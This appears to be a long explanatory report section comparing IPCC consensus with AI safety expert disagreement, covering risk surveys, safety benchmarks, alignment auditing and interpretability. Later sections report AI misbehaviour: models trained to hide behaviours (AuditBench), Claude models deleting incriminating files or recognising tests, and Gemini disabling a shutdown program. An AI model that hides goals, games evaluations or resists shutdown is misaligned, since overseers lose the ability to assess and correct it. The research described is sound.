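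Delegates can get a scientific finding weakened or removed, though they cannot simply invent one. After a 2014 meeting in Berlin, the economist Robert Stavins, a lead author, complained that governments had cut about three quarters of a section on international cooperation. But governments also find it harder to dismiss the summary later, because their own delegates approved it.

### Whether the IPCC is too cautious

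If authors need strong evidence and governments need consensus, a report may leave out alarming possibilities even when they matter most. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue in *Climate change prediction* that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They reviewed comparisons of projections with later observations and found that the panel's reports had underestimated several effects of warming and exaggerated them less often. They think this is partly because scientists value restraint and worry about looking alarmist.

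Sea level is the best-known example. *Recent Climate Observations Compared to Projections* (Rahmstorf, Cazenave and colleagues, 2007) found that the sea had risen by about 3.3 millimetres a year since 1993, while the central projection of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had been less than 2 millimetres a year. In its 2007 report, the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but left out any future acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica because scientists did not yet understand the process well enough to agree on a figure. A reader who looked only at the range could have thought that 59 centimetres was close to the worst case.

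Defenders reply that the 2007 summary stated what the figures left out and warned that the rise could be larger. Its authors could have filled the gap only by guessing at a number that no published research supported. The temperature projections also show no general bias toward caution. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007, including some from the panel's reports, with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with that warming, and the number rose to 14 after the researchers corrected for differences between expected and actual influences on the climate, such as greenhouse gases. The panel's 1990 projection was too high.

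Exaggeration also does harm. One chapter of the 2007 reports said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a claim with no sound scientific basis. The panel had to admit the mistake in 2010, and critics used it to attack reports that were mostly accurate.

The panel has since found a way to report a serious possibility without claiming confidence in it. In 2021 it projected a likely sea-level rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100 if emissions are very high, and added, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres. Someone designing a sea wall for a nuclear power station may need the higher figure more than the likely range, although the evidence for it is much weaker.

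## How far AI safety experts agree

AI safety researchers have much less in common than climate scientists, who can agree on a likely range for sea-level rise because they use the same physics and long measurement records. Many in AI safety describe the field as pre-paradigmatic, using Kuhn's idea of a field that does not yet have a shared research tradition. Researchers start from different assumptions, so a result that impresses one group may seem irrelevant to another.

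Some parts of the field are more settled. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) observes that most interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside AI models, try to break a model's calculations into "features", or distinct concepts. They hope that a complete list of features would explain everything the model does, but they have no agreed test of when the list is complete enough to show that a model is safe.

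### Estimates of the risk

In October 2023, Thomas, Weinstein-Raun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 estimated the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent. Half of them therefore answered 5 percent or less, while the other half must have averaged at least 27 percent.

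At a February 2026 meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, 59 attendees estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100. The median estimate was 25 percent, and the range was 5 to 95 percent. Individual researchers' public estimates are hard to compare because they come with different conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) says that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

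Estimates of risk also depend on how fast AI improves. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert on the panel thought AI was five times as likely to cause a global catastrophe by 2100 if progress up to 2030 was rapid as if it was slow. Two experts whose estimates differ by that much may therefore agree about how dangerous a given system would be and disagree only about when someone will build it.

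Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and answer again. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if nobody takes new precautions.

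| Survey | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues, AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no deadline | Median 5% |
| Meeting of safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | Median 25% |
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
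| Saeri and colleagues, risk experts, 2025 | Dangerous AI capabilities cause catastrophic harm by 2030 | Mean 21.5% |

The last estimate is less alarming than it looks, because "catastrophic" harm could mean financial losses of $100 billion. The table therefore exaggerates how far the groups disagree. But members of each group also disagree a good deal with one another. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts differed most over how likely the worst outcomes were.

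Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, divided the variation in LEAP forecasts into two parts:

total variation = uncertainty within each expert's forecast + disagreement between experts

Roughly half of the total variation came from differences between the experts' central estimates, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty. About half would therefore remain even if the experts all came to give the same central estimate.

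### Dates for human-level AI

Experts disagree about timing partly because they are predicting different things. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not give a 50% chance of fully automating human labour until 2116. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that full automation also requires businesses to put the machines to use. Still, 69 years is a very long time for that, and rewording a question can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

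The LEAP experts defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms very good professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median date for that agreement was 2050, with a 25 percent chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25 percent chance that it comes after 2065. The safety leaders who met in February 2026 gave a median date of 2033 for AGI, even though their definition also covered many physical jobs.

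### Whether opinions are drawing together

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions were nearly identical each time. The respondents' combined forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2061 in the first survey, 2059 in *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) and 2047 in the 2023 survey. Their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, was 5 percent in all three.

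Neither result shows convergence. If every researcher brought their date forward by twelve years, they would disagree as much as before. The clearest convergence was on the value of safety research. About half of researchers in 2016 thought society should give it more priority, and about 70 percent thought so in both later surveys. However, different people answered each time, so some of the increase may come from a change in who does AI research.

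LEAP avoids this problem by surveying the same people again. In the summer of 2025 and nine months later, its members predicted how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The average for superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction, rose from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the two groups fell by about half. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" most likely rose from 38 to 53 percent.

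This is real convergence on how much AI will matter, but people can agree on that and still disagree about whether it will be a disaster. An earlier experiment on the risk itself was less encouraging. Twenty-two forecasters and specialists who disagreed about AI each spent 25 to 100 hours studying and debating the question. By the end they could summarise each other's arguments well, yet the worried specialists still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. Misunderstanding therefore explains little of the disagreement. Saeri and colleagues also say the Delphi method exposes some disagreements without resolving them, and they do not report whether their experts' views converged between rounds.

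### Disagreement about problems and methods

Two researchers can both put the risk of extinction from AI at 5 percent and still disagree about what to study. One may work on loss of control of AI because a failure could kill billions of people. The other may work on fraud or discrimination because AI already harms people in these ways and she can check whether her work helps them. They disagree about how much weight to give each problem, so a better estimate of the risk might not end the dispute.

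The Delphi panel was split over priorities. Each expert listed the three risks out of 24 that worried them most. If they had chosen at random, each risk would have appeared on 12.5 percent of the lists. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on 26.8 percent, followed by concentration of power on 23.5 percent. The experts agreed much more about who should act, and gave most of the responsibility to AI developers and governments.

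Experts' priorities also depend partly on when they expect AGI. Among the leaders at the February 2026 meeting, those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned toward spending more on preventing AI systems from seizing power, while those who expected it later leaned toward spending less. If the two groups agreed on when AGI will arrive, they might disagree less about priorities.

Researchers sometimes describe the division over present and future harms as "AI ethics" versus "AI safety". *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers from both camps and interviewed 17 of them. It recruited most participants through a conference that brings the two camps together. Participants rated four risks, including human extinction and the gradual loss of people's skills. Those from technical, governance and sociotechnical backgrounds (sociotechnical researchers study AI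 together with the people and institutions around it) largely agreed on how serious each risk was. This suggests that the camps are closer than their public arguments imply, though people who refuse to talk to the other side probably don't attend such conferences.

Researchers disagreed more about methods. Technical researchers often test a model with an automated benchmark, a fixed set of tasks or questions with a scoring rule. Human-centred researchers study people who use AI, through experiments, interviews or fieldwork. For serious present-day risks, sociotechnical researchers rated studies of people 0.74 points more useful than automated methods, and technical researchers' preference was 0.32 points smaller. In every group, the preference was 0.33 points smaller for future risks than for present-day ones. By these figures, technical researchers would see almost no difference between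 the two kinds of method for studying human extinction (0.74 − 0.32 − 0.33 = 0.09).

This is partly a disagreement about the solution criterion. A benchmark can show that a model gives fewer harmful answers only if somebody has already decided which answers are harmful, a criticism that several of the technical researchers made. Studies of people have weaknesses too. Critics in the interviews said that some are badly controlled, and companies may replace a model before researchers finish testing it with people. Studies of people can also cost much more. One participant estimated that computational work costs less than $1,000 per paper, while another had to abandon a study of people that would have cost $300,000. In every discipline, researchers wanted to do more work with people than they were doing, so the shortage of such work does not show that they think it useless.

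### Whether the experts are independent

According to the jury theorem, agreement is strong evidence only if experts judge independently and are more likely than not to be right. AI safety researchers have reasons to doubt both conditions. Critics argue that the field's ties to effective altruism and longtermism have encouraged people in it to think alike and have excluded outsiders. Effective altruism is an attempt to find the most effective ways of doing good, and longtermism is the view that protecting future generations should be a priority. Bo and colleagues cite Shazeda Ahmed's team, who published a study of the field's culture in 2024, among these critics.

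This criticism is partly right, because people who read the same books, attend the same meetings and apply to the same funders will probably share some mistakes. But it does not explain everyone's opinion. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were famous AI researchers long before they warned about extinction. Their change of mind, after decades of building the technology, is better evidence than the opinion of someone who entered the field because of the danger.

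Employers can also influence what researchers say. A policy manager whom Bo and colleagues interviewed complained that much of the evidence comes from companies with a commercial reason to make their models look robust. Companies may also want to exaggerate how powerful their models are, and people who live on safety grants have a reason to think the risk is serious. These pressures work in different directions, so an outsider cannot correct for them by raising or lowering every estimate.

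Self-selection makes this worse. Saeri and colleagues could trace 826 of their invitations, and only 20 percent of the people who received them completed the survey. Other participants volunteered. The team acknowledges that such volunteers may worry about AI more than experts in general.

Even a small amount of shared error greatly reduces the value of a large panel. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* experts' estimates is only as accurate as the average of

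*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent experts. With 272 experts and a correlation of 0.1, this comes to fewer than ten. Nobody has measured the true correlation, but 0.1 would be low for people who read much of the same research. A survey of AI models gives an extreme example. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, questioned 241 models from 33 developers, and almost all of them named loss of control as the most likely cause of a catastrophe. Since developers train their models on much of the same text, this is nothing like 241 separate opinions.

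### Whether they are competent

Nobody can check forecasts of human extinction against past cases, so researchers check forecasts of smaller events. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 specialists and superforecasters. The median specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3 percent, roughly eight times the superforecasters' figure. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Their records so far give an outsider no reason to prefer either group's extinction forecasts.

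Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the LEAP experts may have done so too. In a survey that ran from late April to May 11, 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that one model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

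Forecasters are better at predicting test scores than social effects. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews the predictions of 421 people, most of whom had heard of the survey through social media or a newsletter. Their median forecast for a difficult mathematics test was 40 percent, and the best model scored 40.7 percent. But they expected three leading AI companies to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the figure was $30.4 billion. They also gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

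Expertise also goes out of date quickly. Sarma and colleagues note that four companies released major new models within 25 days in late 2025. A safety researcher may spend a year studying how one model fails, and then have to check whether any of the findings apply to the next.

### Why experts may still be the best guide

Experts are still worth consulting despite these weaknesses, because there is little sign that anyone else does better. In the 2022 tournament, the specialists and superforecasters were both much more accurate than educated members of the public. Leaders of AI companies know things that outsiders do not, but they also have more to gain from being believed. Most LEAP forecasts are much less dramatic than these leaders' warnings that superintelligence is near, so a broad panel at least gives the public something to compare those warnings with.

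Experts also agree on more than their estimates of extinction risk suggest. The median LEAP expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it gives society less time to adapt. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which they could all sign because it did not say how large the risk was.

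A wide range of estimates can itself be useful to a government. If competent people put the chance of a catastrophe anywhere from well below 1 percent to above 50 percent, a government would be rash to plan as though one were impossible or certain.

### Attempts to produce agreement

Since 2025 several groups have tried to establish what AI experts can agree on. The best-known attempt is the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio leads. Ninety-six experts worked on the first edition, published in January 2025, with advisers nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. AI changed so quickly that two updates followed that autumn and a second edition in February 2026.

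In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) calls the International AI Safety Report the best synthesis of evidence available to policy makers. But he distinguishes synthesizing evidence from forming a consensus, in which experts who disagree meet repeatedly to seek common ground. The report identifies existing agreement, such as the view that the danger of releasing a model openly depends on how much risk the release adds beyond what people can already do. Experts who accept this still disagree about how large that added risk is.

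More than 100 participants from 11 countries, including the United States and China, helped draw up the Singapore Consensus of May 2025, an agreement on research priorities. Its three parts cover assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. Rival countries and companies can support these priorities because they would all benefit from much of the research. The priorities are also broad enough to include most technical safety work, so a funder could follow them without changing many plans, much as cancer funders could follow patients' request for better and kinder treatment.

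Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference with more than 16,000 attendees in 2024, should organise the search for consensus. It could set up a permanent working group, invite papers that compare conflicting evidence, and hold debates with surveys before and after. He would begin with technical questions that governments need answered, such as which tests of a model are reliable and whether rules should apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Computing power is easy to measure but may be a poor proxy for danger.

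Starting with such questions is sensible because evidence could settle them. But NeurIPS depends heavily on money from the AI industry, which would have a stake in the answers. Bommasani thinks rules on conflicts of interest could manage this. He also accepts that seeking consensus can play down extreme possibilities, as critics say the IPCC does, and that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks.

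### When policy depends on expert approval

If governments agreed to limit AI development, they would need to decide when to relax the limits. Finke considers a treaty that caps the computing power developers may use to train a model. One option is to raise the cap only when a council of AI safety experts approves. The council could estimate the chance of a catastrophe with and without the treaty, or judge whether researchers had solved certain problems, such as proving mathematically that a system will not produce harmful output.

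Finke sees several difficulties with this. Governments might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the council, or accept more risk, and they might refuse to sign a treaty that gave outsiders so much power. Companies that wanted the cap lifted would also try to meet the council's conditions whether or not their systems were safe. He expects that a survey of American and Chinese experts on the main risks and remedies would now produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority.

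The outcome could therefore depend on the voting rule, since a divided council would keep the cap if raising it required a majority but lift it if keeping it required one. Finke instead recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the cap and the governments then decide whether to accept them. Countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

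Waiting for experts to agree is risky because dangerous systems may arrive first. Finke expects opinions to converge as the risks become more apparent, but it may take a disaster to make them clear. Acting early is also risky, because strict limits could delay medical and economic benefits, and governments might choose a poor measure of danger that is hard to replace. Sarma and colleagues suggest preparing for several futures, as military planners prepare for wars they consider unlikely, and deciding in advance which developments would justify a change of plan. For example, officials could revise their assumptions once AI systems carry out more than half of AI research.

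For some decisions experts do not need to agree on the size of the risk. Suppose a precaution would halve the chance of a catastrophe. It is worth paying for if

*p* × 0.5 × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of the catastrophe without the precaution, *L* is the loss it would cause and *C* is the cost of the precaution. If the loss would be 10,000 times the cost, the precaution is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 0.02 percent. Both sides in the 22-person debate should then support it, since even the sceptics put the risk at 0.12 percent. If the loss would be only 100 times the cost, *p* must be above 2 percent, and the two sides will disagree.

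The Delphi experts thought practical, affordable precautions would cut the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities nearly in half, from 21.5 to about 12 percent. But Saeri and colleagues did not specify the precautions, so the experts may have been imagining quite different ones.

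## Test scores and practical tasks as measures of progress in AI safety

Researchers who agree that a precaution is worth taking still have to find out whether it works. In much of machine learning, researchers measure progress with a number. People who design the structure of AI models try to lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and people who make models run faster measure their speed. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Sam Marks (2025) complains that alignment researchers have no such number.

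Marks, who works at the AI company Anthropic, imagines an alignment researcher explaining her job to a friend. The researcher wants AI systems to do what their developers intend, but she can't say whether stopping models from cheating on coding tasks would be real progress, because that would depend on how the method worked. Marks thinks this vagueness puts off newcomers and leaves a few prominent people to decide which work matters. Researchers may learn how well a project went only from how people receive the finished paper. With a scored task, they find out sooner, and people with different theories can all attempt it.

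The score is nearly always a proxy, because the AI systems that worry researchers most do not exist yet. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind suggests that researchers ask whether success at the task would convince them they were closer to their goal. A lie detector that only flags a model when it writes "I should lie now" could get full marks on a test and miss a model that deceives people more carefully. The score should also not rise for unrelated reasons, and it has to stay informative when people try hard to raise it. Doctors have the same difficulty with surrogate outcomes such as amyloid scans.

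### Safety benchmarks that tracked general ability

Many early safety scores rose simply because models were becoming more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) showed this with 26 chat models in *Safetywashing*. They combined each model's results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one ability score, then compared the models' ranking by ability with their rankings on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100 percent would mean identical rankings, while a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

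| Benchmark | What a high score should show | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It does not repeat common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 79% |
| CrowS-Pairs | It does not favour stereotypes | 29% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It behaves ethically in text-based games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |

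The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, and ETHICS correlated more strongly than that with general ability. A company could therefore train a larger model, see its ETHICS score rise and announce an advance in safety. Ren and colleagues called this "safetywashing", whether or not anyone meant to mislead.

A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is still an improvement. But if larger models repeat fewer of them anyway, safety researchers can't take credit for the improvement. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since a badly designed test might measure nothing.

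The formula used to score a test can matter as much as the test's subject. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy because it also rewards correct answers. Another score, which measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a 20 percent correlation with accuracy.

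These results describe models from 2024 and earlier, but newer studies have found related problems. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Safety benchmarks labelled as measuring the same thing often ranked the models differently. These differences don't show which benchmarks are wrong, because "bias" or "refusal" can reasonably mean several things. But BBQ, a set of questions about stereotypes, did look mislabelled as a bias benchmark. Accuracy on it tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

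Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, looked at four benchmarks for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as email. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of agents at work and decide which are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

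F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that labels every record "unsafe" without reading it catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Since 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, its precision is 0.527, and its F1 score is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues scored had lower F1 scores than this, although all five could to some extent tell safe records from unsafe ones.

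Among the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, the small model Llama-3.1-8B had the safest score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. It came last at recognising harmless records in R-Judge, correctly identifying only 4 percent of them. The AgentHarm score does not distinguish between refusing a harmful task and failing at it, so a model can look safe because it is incompetent. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes a similar point about GPT-2, an early language model that lacked the knowledge to help anyone design a weapon. GPT-5 has far more knowledge and may therefore be more dangerous.

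Some safety benchmarks that test similar behaviour give similar results. Models that resisted harmful tasks in AgentHarm also tended to resist a separate set of harmful requests, even after Wang and colleagues adjusted for differences in general knowledge. A benchmark can therefore be a reasonable measure of one kind of behaviour, but a developer who treats it as a measure of overall safety may choose the wrong model.

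### Marks's proposal and Ngo's objections

Marks was considering alignment auditing, a narrower task than measuring safety as a whole. It means investigating a model for hidden goals or unwanted behaviour. To practise it, researchers train a model to have a fault and then ask investigators who don't know what the fault is to find it. Human investigators can do this only once with each model, because afterwards they know the answer. AI agents can start each audit without that knowledge, so researchers can repeat the same audit with and without a particular tool to see how much it helps.

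In August 2025 Marks proposed making this the measure of progress. An auditing researcher's job would be to build tools that help agents find more faults in a standard set of test models. For example, researchers who study how a model changes during training would test their methods by giving them to an agent and seeing whether the agent could discover that training on insecure code had made a model misbehave in other ways.

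Marks acknowledged that the measure was not ready. The field had only one good model for open-ended audits, which had taken 8 to 12 person-months to build. Researchers would also need models with faults that nobody had planted, since a tool might work only on planted ones. He suggested testing whether agents could find the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o.

The researcher Richard Ngo replied that "numbers-go-up science" is a contradiction in terms. Drawing on Kuhn, he argued that great scientists develop new ways of describing the world, which nobody can score against the old ones. He thought machine learning researchers' focus on improving metrics was a large part of the alignment problem, because it had produced powerful systems without deep explanations of how they think.

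Marks answered that people with a real insight can often prove it by solving a problem nobody else can. Atomic physicists did this in 1945 by producing a bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible. He accepted that a new theory might change which problems matter, but said that if Ngo was worried about that, Ngo should explain why auditing in particular was a bad problem to choose.

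Ngo thought the difficulty was more general. Predicting which open questions in biology the theory of evolution would answer was about as hard as coming up with the theory. If physicists had picked a number to improve after Galileo, they would have missed most of what came later, because they could not have known which numbers mattered. He also defended some of what Marks saw as problems. He argued that alignment is confusing, so junior researchers ought to be unsure what to work on, and a bad measure would only give them false confidence. In his view, people who already know which number they want to raise are doing engineering. He thought some people should do that, but that they won't get far without a scientific foundation.

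In his last reply, Marks agreed that a bad measure is worse than none. He said he was proposing one particular measure after long work on the subject, not inviting everyone to invent their own. He also thought Ngo had shown only that confusion is normal in a pre-paradigmatic field, not that it would be harmful to find a better way of telling which research was making progress.

Ngo's examples are convincing about theories, and they resemble the earlier argument that nobody can foresee the uses of pure research. But Marks wanted to measure tools for finding faults. If a tool can't find a planted fault, it is fair to doubt that it will find an unknown one. The score would do harm if funders also used it to judge other work, since someone who spent five years on a theory of how AI systems form goals would score nothing during that time.

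Two other researchers raised more practical doubts. Fabien Roger expected most tools to find a given fault either nearly always or almost never, so he thought it mattered little whether a tool raised an agent's success from 50 to 60 percent. He thought the hard part was building good test models, and Marks agreed. Ryan Greenblatt worried that the test models would be too unlike the dangerous systems he had in mind. Current models are bad at hiding information, so simply questioning them works well, but he did not expect that to last.

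### What AuditBench found

Marks and his colleagues have since built a much larger set of test models, described in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model flatters every user, for example, while another quietly favours Russia's interests when it discusses foreign policy. A third gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic.

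Sheshadri and colleagues made four versions of each behaviour by combining two ways to implant it with two ways to teach the model to hide it. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations, and others from 40,000 invented documents that described it. Before learning to hide it, the models trained on documents admitted the behaviour in response to about half of the test prompts. The more effective hiding method reduced this to about 2 percent.

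The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned the test model, used whatever tool it had, and then made up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated each audit 16 times and compared 13 set-ups, including the ones below.

| What the agent could use | Audits that succeeded |
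|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper: the test model continues a piece of plain text | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper: the test model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper: the test model continues a reply that someone else began | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, another auditing program | 30.9% |
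| Changes inside the model meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The helper was a second AI model that wrote many varied prompts, ran them and gave the agent the results. Without it, agents made poor use of the same techniques. They never tried text completion in two thirds of the audits that offered it. Some tools made the agent's results worse by misleading it. When the researchers altered models to be more honest, the models often reported faults they did not have, and the agents wasted time on those.

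These results support Marks on one point. Several tools produced useful evidence when the researchers tested them alone but did not help an agent reach the right answer, and the team could learn this only by running whole audits. In one case, a tool detected that a model was thinking about the format of programming contests. This was a strong clue, because the model cheated on programming problems by writing answers that passed only the known tests. But the agents asked the model general questions about puzzles and coding instead of following up on the clue.

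But the averages combine very different results from different test models. Text completion with a helper succeeded in more than 80 percent of audits of the models trained on documents, probably because those models readily produced text like their training documents. Among models trained on conversations and given the stronger training in secrecy, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. Every tool would have looked nearly useless on a benchmark made up only of these models.

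Nobody knows which of the 56 models is most like a dangerous future system, and perhaps none is a close match. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that a deliberately planted behaviour may leave clearer traces than one that develops by itself. Greenblatt's worry therefore remains, though the benchmark does show how much the choice of test model matters.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a score of zero

A model can also do well on a test because it recognises that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that test conditions always differ to some degree from real use, and that a capable model may detect the difference. Anthropic found a clear case of this when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025.

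Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a test that put the model into 100 invented situations designed to elicit misbehavior. In one, the model worked for a company and could delete files that proved its own misconduct. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11 percent of the situations. The card reports no misbehavior from Claude Sonnet 4.5, but more than 80 percent of the time the model's output included a remark that the situation looked like a test.

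Anthropic's researchers wanted to know what it would do if it were less aware of being tested. While a model reads and writes, its internal state at each step is a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for patterns in these numbers that went with recognising a test. They found one by comparing the model's state when it read that an AI was talking to a user with its state when it read that an AI was undergoing a test. They then weakened the pattern as the model worked:

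new state = *h* − *αv*

Here *h* is the original state, *v* is the pattern and *α* sets how strongly the researchers suppress it. Changing a model's internal state in this way is called steering.

Suppressing each of these patterns made the model mention tests less often. With some patterns suppressed, the model still never misbehaved. With most of the others, it misbehaved in 1 to 5 percent of the situations, and the highest rate was 8 to 9 percent. Suppressing ten random patterns of similar strength caused no misbehaviour, so the effect was probably not just the result of disturbing the model.

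The 8 percent is the highest result from many attempts, with the steering strength adjusted to produce visible effects, though people often quote it as the rate that the test had hidden. The researchers could not rule out that some of the patterns also carried information about ethics, in which case suppressing them would have weakened more than the model's awareness of tests. In the example with the incriminating files, they thought the steering might simply have made the model reason less well.

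Some of the improvement over Sonnet 4 was probably real. Even Sonnet 4.5's highest rate was below Sonnet 4's 11 percent. In a test about sabotaging research, steering raised Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour from zero to a few percent, compared with over 40 percent for Sonnet 4. In a test about financial crime, Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour stayed at zero. But the score of zero was misleading, because it partly measured how well the model could recognise a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model for deception, could not rule out the same explanation for the model's good results in its tests.

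Anthropic points out that noticing a test might remind a model of its ethical principles, so the model was not necessarily deceiving anyone. The reason makes little difference to measurement, because either way the model may behave worse when nothing reminds it. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, although this had so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

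### Google DeepMind's change of course

The experiment on Sonnet 4.5 was a success for interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model. The researchers understood enough of the model to show that a safety score was unreliable, though they did not understand all of it. In December 2025 Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it would aim for results of this kind. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said the Sonnet 4.5 work was one of the cases that had influenced him.

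The team previously hoped to reverse-engineer AI models, explaining their behaviour almost completely in terms of their parts. It now starts from a problem that matters for safety and picks a practical task on today's models as a proxy for it. Researchers may still explore out of curiosity for a limited time, often about two weeks, but they should then be able to show that their findings help with some task or correctly predict how a model will behave.

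The team also tries the simplest method first. In one experiment, Google's model Gemini was solving maths problems and sometimes disabled a program that was about to shut it down, which looked like self-preservation. The team read Gemini's written reasoning and found confusion about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they told it clearly that the shutdown came first, it always complied, so they didn't need to look inside the model.

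The team changed course partly because AI had advanced so quickly and partly because of what had and had not worked in interpretability. But it thinks the strongest argument for the new approach is its apparent impact. To show why practical tasks matter, the team describes its research on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that represents a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Ideally, each feature is a recognisable concept. Researchers judged these networks by how accurately they could rebuild the original state from a small number of features.

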